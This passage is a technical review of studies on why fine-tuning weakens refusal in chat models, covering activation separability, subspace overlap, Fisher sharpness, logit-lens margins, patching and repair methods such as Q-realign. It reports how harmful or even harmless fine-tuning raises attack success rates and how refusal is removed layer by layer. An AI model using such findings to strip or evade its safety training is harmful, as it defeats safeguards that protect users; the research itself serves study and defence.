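The pattern was similar with 15% harmful data. The separability ratio also fell, but the developers plot it as a curve over the layers, so its fall is harder to measure than the rise in harmful answers. The second row is the most relevant to prediction because the groups had begun to overlap while the model still gave few harmful answers. But this is one series, and the plots show only two directions of activations averaged over all tokens. Lee and colleagues found that this kind of averaging gave much weaker separation in Llama-3.1-8B than using the last token.

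### Restoring separation mostly restored safety

Quantization involves choosing how to scale and clip a model's numbers before rounding them. Q-realign tunes these choices with 150 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. One part of its loss separates the harmful activations from the harmless ones again, and another keeps the harmless activations where they were. After fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, the results were:

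| Model | Harmful score, fine-tuned | Harmful score, repaired | Knowledge test, fine-tuned | Knowledge test, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 44.23 | 8.65 | 48.30% | 47.77% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 67.11 | 4.02 | 68.78% | 66.47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.38 | 5.78 | 74.29% | 72.79% |

In the series with 5% harmful data, the repair lowered the harmful score from 40.38 to 7.88. Separability rose at most layers, and more of the middle and deep layers decoded to refusals. Lower precision alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. When the developers reduced the harmful share of the tuning prompts from 75% to 50%, the repaired Llama-2 scored 15.77 instead of 8.65.

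However, a low harmful score does not always mean that the model refused. With four bits per weight and activation, the score fell to 2.88, but accuracy on the knowledge test fell to 28.36% and the text became less coherent. The developers accept that the low score is meaningless in this case. They also use a very loose list of phrases to identify refusals, including "illegal", "creativity" and "awesome coffee", any of which could appear in a compliant answer.

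The repair by Q-realign also doesn't isolate separation as the cause. In the patching experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, clear separation at layer 12 was not enough to restore refusal. Q-realign adjusts the layers one after another, including the later ones, so it may repair both the separation and the step from recognizing harm to refusing.

Gemma ended up more harmful than Qwen2.5-7B, although it is sturdier by the Geometric Fragility Score. This is only indirect evidence about forecasts made from the starting model, because the score was meant for harmless data and the two models may not have started equally safe. The fine-tuning data also mattered, as in Hsiung and colleagues' experiments. Llama-2 scored 56.54 after training on film-review sentiment, 44.23 on Alpaca and 21.53 on school mathematics.

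### How subspace overlap works

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared the main directions in which activations vary on harmful text with those on harmless text. The study covered Llama-3.2 1B, Llama-2 7B and the 1.5B, 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5.

For each set of prompts, they stack the activations at one layer into a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition. They keep the smallest number of top directions whose squared singular values make up a chosen share η of the total. If Q₁ and Q₂ contain the k₁ and k₂ directions they keep for the two sets, then

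overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The numerator is the sum of the squared cosines between every direction in one set and every direction in the other. The overlap is 0 if the two subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if the smaller lies entirely inside the larger. Random subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of max(k₁, k₂)/d, which is about 0.10 for 100 and 150 directions in 1,536 dimensions.

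The harmless prompts were 5,000 competition mathematics problems. One set of harmful prompts came from BeaverTails and the other from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated statements used to study hate speech. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded activations at the last token the model generated and averaged the overlap across layers 65% to 90% of the way through the network. They measured the safety-trained models and versions fine-tuned on mathematics, with and without harmful examples.

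Every pair of sets overlapped more than expected by chance. The two harmful sets did not always overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems, although they should have if harmful text used its own region of activation space. The results were similar when the researchers used earlier tokens or replaced the mathematics problems with harmless prompts from a refusal dataset, but they ran these checks only on small Qwen models.

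Ponkshe and colleagues conclude from these results and their experiments on weights that safety is entangled with general learning. In an earlier version, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, they reported "no evidence of a subspace that selectively governs safety". They later added "linearly" to the title, and they write in an appendix that their findings are compatible with refusal directions. In their view, a direction can control refusal in one model on one set of prompts without belonging to a stable subspace that is specific to safety and survives fine-tuning.

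That is a reasonable distinction, but they also write that safety alignment "is not linearly separable in LLMs", and subspace overlap cannot show this. The measure compares the directions along which two groups vary and ignores where each group is centered. The published formula also doesn't subtract the average activation, so if all activations share a large average, that average becomes a top direction for every set and raises the overlap. A linear probe could almost certainly tell BeaverTails questions from mathematics problems by vocabulary alone.

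### The same pattern in the weights

In the weight experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues took the difference between the pretrained and safety-trained weights and found its largest directions. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, they would matter for harmfulness but not for mathematics.

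The table shows how much of the full effect remained when the researchers kept a quarter of the directions. These figures are calculated from the researchers' scores. Harmfulness is the average rating of the model's answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Mathematics gain, alignment directions | Mathematics gain, random directions | Harmfulness gain, alignment directions | Harmfulness gain, random directions |
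|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama-2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

The alignment directions helped mathematics in four of the five models, so they are not specific to safety. But Ponkshe and colleagues overstate the similarity when they say that these directions amplify both behaviours equally. In the three largest models, the advantage over random directions was clearly bigger for harmfulness than for mathematics. The mathematics figures are rough, since one percentage point of accuracy is up to 14% of the full gain, but the results are consistent with the possibility that some directions could matter more to safety than to other abilities.

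They also found that the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than either did with the alignment update. This may be partly because they made both updates themselves, from the same starting model with the same settings, while the alignment update came from each developer's much longer training.

### Full overlap with perfect separation

A two-dimensional example shows how subspace overlap and probe accuracy can both be high. Suppose four harmful prompts have the activations (−10, 0.8), (−5, 1.2), (5, 1.2) and (10, 0.8), and four harmless ones have (−10, −0.8), (−5, −1.2), (5, −1.2) and (10, −0.8). The first coordinate might represent topic, which varies widely in both groups. It accounts for 98% of the total squared length in each group, so with η at 0.9 the method keeps only the first axis for both, and their overlap is 1. The second coordinate is positive for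 every harmful prompt and negative for every harmless one, so a probe that uses it has an AUROC of 1.

The next table covers four ways fine-tuning might change these activations. The frozen probe always uses the second coordinate, while the retrained probe can use a new direction. For the Fisher score, which Hossain and colleagues used on guard models, each group's spread is the root-mean-square distance of its activations from the group's average.

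| Invented case | Overlap | Distance between averages | Fisher score | Frozen-probe AUROC | Retrained-probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap halved | 1 | 1 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Spread along first axis doubled | 1 | 2 | 0.06 | 1 | 1 |
| Axes swapped | 1 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Gap closed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Overlap stays at 1 even when the gap closes and no linear probe can separate the groups. The Fisher score falls by the same amount whether the gap narrows or an irrelevant spread widens. Only the two probes together can show that the separation has moved to another direction.

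Trained networks can have the same structure. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by both, but in the layer just before the output, the simple feature explained over 50% of the variance and the complex one only about 5%. A plot of the top principal components showed clear clusters for the simple feature and no visible pattern for the complex one. If harmfulness explains a similarly small share of the variance in a chat model, comparing the directions with the most variance could miss it too.

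### What the choice of measure leaves unexplained

The studies asked different questions about separation:

| Measure | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | Does the old direction still rank the prompts? | Mostly yes in six chat models |
| Retrained probe | Can any linear boundary separate them now? | Yes in two Qwen2.5 models, with 98% accuracy |
| Separability ratio | How well separated are the groups at each layer? | Less well after fine-tuning in Q-realign's experiments |
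| Subspace overlap | Do the groups vary along the same directions? | More than chance in five models |

Zhu and colleagues obtained the retrained-probe result by training new probes on Qwen2.5-3B and 7B after fine-tuning on harmless reasoning examples. They used a second probe to predict whether the model would refuse or comply. Before fine-tuning, it did better than always guessing the more common outcome, at least in the layers they considered most relevant to safety, but afterwards it did no better at any layer. They conclude that the models still detected harm but that this no longer led them to refuse. Another possibility is that refusal or compliance was now determined later, during reasoning, and could not yet be detected at the point where the probe was applied.

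Subspace overlap doesn't measure whether the groups are separable, so it doesn't conflict with any of the probe results. Q-realign's result is also compatible, up to a point, with a high AUROC. If both groups are normally distributed, halving Cohen's d from 6 to 3 lowers AUROC only from nearly 1 to 0.983.

*DataShield* used the same kind of plot as Q-realign, also after harmless fine-tuning, but found the groups clearly separable in Llama-3-8B. This may be because the model was different, or because Q-realign's developers averaged activations over all tokens, whereas *DataShield* used the last token of the prompt for its other measurements of harmfulness. Ten epochs of training may also reduce separation more than a short run. The complete collapse in Granite Guardian is a separate case, since that model may have broken.

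*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) provides evidence that models differ even under a single method. It tests a scanner for altered safety training on 14 model configurations from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. Some alterations collapsed or rotated the separation between harmful and harmless content, while others left it intact. With thresholds set on the other models, the scanner classified 10 of the 14 correctly. Random guessing with a fair coin would do at least as well about 9% of the time.

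Ponkshe and colleagues measured overlap in five safety-trained models and fine-tuned all five on the same harmful examples, so their data could be used for a small test of whether overlap predicts the rise in harmfulness. The average harmfulness rating rose by 1.67 points in Llama-2 7B and 1.27 in Llama-3.2 1B, but only by 0.54 to 0.82 in the three Qwen models. They don't compare these rises with the overlap before fine-tuning. Such a comparison would be weak evidence, since the five models come from only two families and Llama-3.2 1B already had a rating of 2.80 before fine-tuning.

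## One hundred harmless examples and the last layers

Harmful and harmless prompts often stay separable after a model has stopped refusing, so something must fail between recognizing harm and declining the request. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, place the failure in the last layers. On their account, safety training mainly connects the model's existing representation of harm to refusal. Fine-tuning on harmless data breaks this connection, which they call output routing, but leaves the representation intact. Part of their evidence is how sensitive refusal is to weight changes, which *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also studies.

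### What 25 updates did

Guo and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each as released and in two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 safety examples and the other on about 10,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals from GPT-4o. They then trained every version on 100 random Alpaca examples, which took only 25 updates when all the weights could change. The attack success rate in the table is the share of harmful prompts whose answers GPT-4o mini judged unsafe. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

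| Model | Extra safety examples | Attack success before | After, all weights | After, LoRA | MMLU before | MMLU after, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 2.4% | 68.6% | 55.0% |
| Llama | 256 | 0% | 85.7% | 24.5% | 66.5% | 52.5% |
| Llama | 10,000 | 0% | 59.6% | 11.0% | 63.1% | 47.2% |
| Qwen | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 4.5% | 74.3% | 69.7% |
| Qwen | 256 | 0% | 72.4% | 0.1% | 74.0% | 70.9% |
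| Qwen | 10,000 | 0% | 67.5% | 2.5% | 73.7% | 68.7% |

LoRA did far less damage than training all the weights, and both released models became slightly safer. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose Qwen-2.5-7B answered every harmful prompt after LoRA training on 10 Alpaca examples. The model and the data source are the same, so differences in the training settings, the prompts or the judging must greatly affect how fragile a model appears.

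Guo and colleagues stress that general ability suffered much less than safety, which is true of Qwen but less so of Llama. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU. Llama lost 31% to 42% of its margin above that level, while Qwen lost 6% to 10%. After full training on 5,000 examples, Llama scored only 28% to 31%, so it had lost nearly all the knowledge the test measures, along with its refusal.

They also tested a rival explanation, that the damage comes from a few harmless examples whose gradients resemble those of harmful ones. They ranked Alpaca examples by this resemblance and trained Llama on the 100 with the least. Attack success still reached 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second way of selecting examples gave 62% to 71%. The choice of examples therefore affects how much refusal a model loses, as Hsiung and colleagues also found, but leaving out those that most resemble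 harmful ones doesn't prevent the loss.

### Fisher information and its concentration

Fisher information measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its weights. If the weights change by Δ, the output probabilities change by about

½ Δᵀ F Δ

where F is the Fisher matrix and the change is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The eigenvectors of F are perpendicular directions in the space of weights, and each eigenvalue gives the sensitivity, or sharpness, along its direction. A move of 0.1 along a direction with a sharpness of 100 changes the output by ½ × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. The same move along a direction with a sharpness of 1 changes it by 0.005.

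Guo and colleagues estimated F separately for each weight matrix. For safety, they computed the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal on each of 100 harmful prompts. For comparison, they did the same for the correct answers to 100 science questions from the SciQ dataset. In the released model, the sharpest direction accounted for 0.491 of the safety total (the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues) and 0.271 of the science total. The contrast was greatest in the second-to-last layer, where the shares were 0.718 for safety and 0.223 for science.

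They conclude that refusal depends on fewer weight directions than science knowledge does. But the difference might come from how similarly the answers are worded. Labunets showed that refusals with the same opening words produce gradients that point in similar directions, and GPT-4o's refusals probably resemble one another much more than the answers to 100 science questions do. A fairer comparison would use a harmless task with equally repetitive answers, such as replying to every recipe request with the same sentence.

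### Did sharpness rise because refusal fell?

The extra training on 10,000 safety examples lowered the sharpness for safety by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it in the last ones. The largest rise, 11.2-fold, was in the last layer's down-projection, the matrix that writes the feed-forward network's output back into the activation. The rise there was only about 1.2-fold for a model trained on SciQ and then on the same kind of harmless data. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that fine-tuning has made the refusal pathway fragile.

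The way they estimate sharpness makes this interpretation doubtful. They always use the gradient for a fixed refusal, and that gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident in the refusal. If p is the probability of a refusal's first word, the gradient with respect to that word's score is 1 − p, and its square enters the Fisher estimate:

| Probability of the refusal word | Fixed-refusal estimate, (1 − p)² | Standard Fisher information, p(1 − p) |
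|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 0.967 | 0.0011 | 0.032 |
| 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.09 |

The last column gives the standard measure, which averages over the model's own outputs, for a model that chooses between one refusal word and one other word. A fall in p from 0.99 to 0.967 is enough to raise the estimate in the middle column 11-fold. That estimate keeps rising as refusal disappears, even when the standard measure has fallen again.

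This could explain why safety training appeared to flatten the geometry so much, because the 100 harmful prompts came from the 10,000 examples the model had just learned to refuse. It could also explain much of the later rise, since the fine-tuned model gives those refusals a lower probability. In that case, sharpness rose because the model had stopped refusing, so the rise isn't evidence of why it stopped. But a poorer fit should tend to raise the estimate in every layer, so it doesn't explain why sharpness fell in the middle layers. Estimating the Fisher matrix from the model's own answers to new prompts would show how much of the pattern remains.

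### Reading refusal and compliance layer by layer

To see what happens inside the model as it starts its answer, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens. This method takes the activation at an intermediate layer and applies the model's final step to it, as if the remaining layers did not exist. The result is a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary. They then computed

margin = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

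at each layer, averaged over harmful prompts. In the Llama version with 10,000 safety examples, the refusal score grew through the late layers and the margin was positive near the output. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still grew, but the compliance score rose earlier and reached a higher level, and the margin never became positive.

Guo and colleagues take the growing refusal score as a sign that the refusal signal survives. But only differences between scores affect the output. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the refusal score can grow just because the scores of most words grow. Measuring the refusal score on harmless prompts as well would help, since a surviving signal should make it higher on harmful ones. Probes are better evidence that information about harm survives, although much of what they detect was there before safety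 training.

Even without fine-tuning, a model can also fail to refuse a prompt that it has internally recognized as dangerous. *SafeDepth* (2026) studied models that skip some layers to save computation. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, a probe at layer 20 rated the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In some cases, whether the model refused or answered harmfully depended on whether a single later layer was run or skipped. However, the refusal directions' response weakened in *RefusalGuard*, so the signal may already have been weaker when it reached the later layers. This is a reason to doubt that fine-tuning damages only the last step.

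### What a final-layer patch can locate

The main causal evidence comes from activation patching. At the position where the answer begins, Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned Llama's activation with the safety-trained version's and measured how far this moved the margin:

effect = (patched margin − fine-tuned margin) / (safety-trained margin − fine-tuned margin)

Patching the final layer had an effect of 0.969, where 1 means that the patch restores the whole margin. The reverse patch made the safety-trained model's margin negative. They conclude that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change.

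That conclusion doesn't follow, because after the final layer the model only normalizes the activation and converts it into word scores. If fine-tuning had left those two steps unchanged, the patch would have restored exactly 100%, wherever in the network the damage was. The missing 3.1% shows that fine-tuning changed them slightly. Since the final-layer patch can't show where the damage is, *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* uses it only as a ceiling for comparing earlier layers.

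The results for earlier layers are more informative. Guo and colleagues found that the effect grew with depth and was largest in the last layers, which would fit damage there. But they replaced the activation at only one position in the prompt. Later layers could still use the fine-tuned model's activations at the other positions, which may have made patches in the middle layers look weaker.

In Llama fine-tuned with LoRA on harmful examples, by contrast, patching every position about halfway through the network restored refusal, so changes to the last layers were not enough by themselves to stop it. Guo and colleagues trained their models differently, on harmless data. Repeating the full patch on those models would show whether harmless data weakens refusal through changes later in the network.

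Experiments that restrict training to a few layers also suggest that fine-tuning can remove refusal at either end of the network. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports that 100 harmful examples cut refusal in Llama-3.1-8B to at most 1% when only the last four layers were trainable, and Llama Guard judged 70% to 75% of the answers unsafe. When only the first four were trainable, refusal fell to at most 3%, and 90% to 94% of the answers were judged unsafe. Freezing the first 18 layers moved the point at which patching restores refusal from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28, so where fine-tuning removes refusal evidently depends on which weights it can change.

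In three other models, training only the last four layers removed most refusals but produced few harmful answers. Llama Guard classified at most 28% of Tulu's answers, 12% of OLMo-2-7B's and 2% of Qwen2.5-14B's as unsafe. Changes near the output may therefore affect the wording of a refusal more than whether the model complies. That is a problem for the view that the last layers determine whether a model refuses, especially when the evidence is a margin between two lists of words.

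### Ten safety examples restore refusal

If fine-tuning breaks only the connection to refusal, a little training should repair it. In both model families, 10 safety examples brought attack success back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000 Alpaca examples. Even without further training, starting the answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry" lowered attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama version with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with 10,000.

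Such a quick recovery fits the routing account, but it also fits other explanations. Guo and colleagues don't report how many examples a model without earlier safety training would need to learn the same refusals. They also don't test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, and a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of 0%. Scores on multiple-choice tests mostly held steady, but those tests don't measure over-refusal. The apology is even weaker evidence, because any model trained on ordinary text has learned that "I'm sorry" often comes before a refusal and may just be continuing the sentence.

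Bach et al. (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning*, also start from the idea that a model keeps much of its earlier geometry after fine-tuning. Their method uses the curvature of the loss to find small weight changes that make harmful answers less likely while preserving what the model learned from fine-tuning. Because this repair works, it's less likely that fine-tuning destroys everything safety training built, but we can't tell from it which layers caused the failure.

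### Why a harmless update might turn towards safety

Guo and colleagues describe where sharpness changes, while *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tries to explain why training on harmless examples would reach the sensitive directions. A random update would almost entirely miss them, but fine-tuning updates aren't random, and the direction of steepest descent changes as the weights move.

The argument has three conditions. A few weight directions must account for nearly all the sensitivity of safe behaviour, and the first fine-tuning step must be almost perpendicular to them. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss must then turn the path towards them. If g is the gradient of that loss at the start and H is its matrix of second derivatives, the weights after a short time t have moved by

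−t g + (t²/2) H g

plus smaller terms. The first part avoids the sensitive directions, but the second part need not.

An example with two weights shows the mechanism. Let x be an ordinary weight and y a safety-critical one, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x + xy. At the start, y has no effect on the loss, so training changes only x. Once x has grown, lowering y also lowers the loss. After a short time t, x is about t and y is about −t²/2. If the damage to safety is 50y², it is about 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16, consistent with the fourth-power law.

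The published proof of the general law has a gap. It first puts a lower limit on the damage caused by movement in the sensitive directions, with an error that can be as large as the cube of the total movement. Total movement grows in proportion to t, so the combined result has the form

damage ≥ a t⁴ − b t³

with positive constants a and b. For short times, which are the only ones the proof covers, t³ is much larger than t⁴. With both constants equal to 1 and t at 0.1, the right-hand side is −0.0009, and damage can't be negative anyway. The two-weight example has no such error term, so the mechanism is possible, but the proof doesn't establish the law for language models.

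Even a complete proof would apply only to models that meet the conditions. The main version assumes that the starting model responds ideally to safety prompts, though an appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about the shape of the loss. If the sensitive directions rotate during training, the bending must also outweigh the rotation. Most importantly, the third condition assumes that harmless training turns towards safety-critical weights. Calculating this effect in a real model required too much computation, so the claim that alignment must degrade depends on an effect that nobody measured.

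*A loss curvature account of fine-tuning fragility* tests a related idea in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. The researchers fine-tuned the model on a narrow set of data, then resumed training on its original kind of data. They split each change in the fine-tuning loss into a part that depends on whether the new updates point against the earlier fine-tuning and a part that depends on curvature. The curvature part mattered more when less ordinary text had been mixed into the fine-tuning data. Training can therefore erase a learned behaviour even when the two gradients don't conflict. But the experiment only measures how much the loss rises when the model moves through a sharply curved region. It doesn't test whether curvature steers the model into such a region, and it doesn't involve refusal.

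### The overlap score

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* includes a test on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. The researchers estimated a safety Fisher matrix from 100 safe answers and fine-tuned each model on seven datasets. With v for the resulting weight change, compressed by a random projection to make the calculation feasible, they computed

overlap score = vᵀ F v

A high score means that fine-tuning moved the weights far in directions to which safe answers are sensitive. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the models' answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5 (harmful). The table gives the average ratings:

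| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Chat summaries | 2.15 | 1.77 | 2.07 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 | 2.68 | 1.31 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 | 3.63 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples chosen to do damage | 3.68 | 3.70 | 3.15 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 3.94 | 4.71 |
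| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 3.92 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.55 | 4.89 |

When all the weights could change, the overlap score was higher for the explicitly harmful data and the two kinds of bad advice than for the harmless data. It did not separate the Alpaca examples chosen to do damage from the harmless data. Under LoRA, the score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Llama's harmfulness rating stayed at its starting level after LoRA training on summaries or mathematics, so fine-tuning does not always make a model more harmful.

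The score is intended to assess risk before deployment, and it doesn't require testing the model on harmful prompts. But it requires the weight change, so, like Paul's measurements of LoRA matrices, it can only screen models that have already been fine-tuned. It also ranks datasets within a model rather than comparing starting models.

### Curvature before fine-tuning

Neither study used curvature measured before fine-tuning to rank models by fragility. Guo and colleagues came closest by measuring the safety sharpness of two versions of Llama before fine-tuning them. The version with 10,000 safety examples was about 100 times flatter than the released model. Its attack success rose by 59.6 points after fine-tuning, compared with 69.2 for the released model. This 9.6-point gap may be real, since repeated measurements with random examples differed by up to about four points. But if sharpness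 before fine-tuning determined fragility, such a large difference in sharpness should have produced a much larger gap.

The version with 256 safety examples would have made a better test, but Guo and colleagues don't report its sharpness. That version started with an attack success rate of 0%, like the version with 10,000, but its rate rose the most of the three versions in both model families, on both Alpaca and Dolly.

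Their results also limit how well any score based only on the starting model could predict the effect of fine-tuning. After training on Alpaca, the released Llama had a higher attack success rate than the released Qwen, 75.4% against 63.6%. After training on Dolly, Qwen's was higher, 73.6% against 66.9%. Across all six versions, the rank correlation between the rise in attack success after Alpaca and the rise after Dolly is 0.54, calculated from their figures. A score that ranked the models perfectly for one dataset would therefore rank them only moderately well for the other.

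The ratings in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also depend on the training data. With all weights trainable, Qwen became much more harmful than Llama after training on the mathematics problems, but the two were close after training on the bad advice. The training settings may explain part of this, since Qwen's learning rate was twice Llama's.

The study does propose a measure that takes the data into account. It would measure how strongly the curvature of a task's loss turns the first updates towards the directions that matter for safety. This would give each combination of model and dataset its own score before any fine-tuning. The researchers recommend estimating it, but left it out of their own experiments because it required too much computation.
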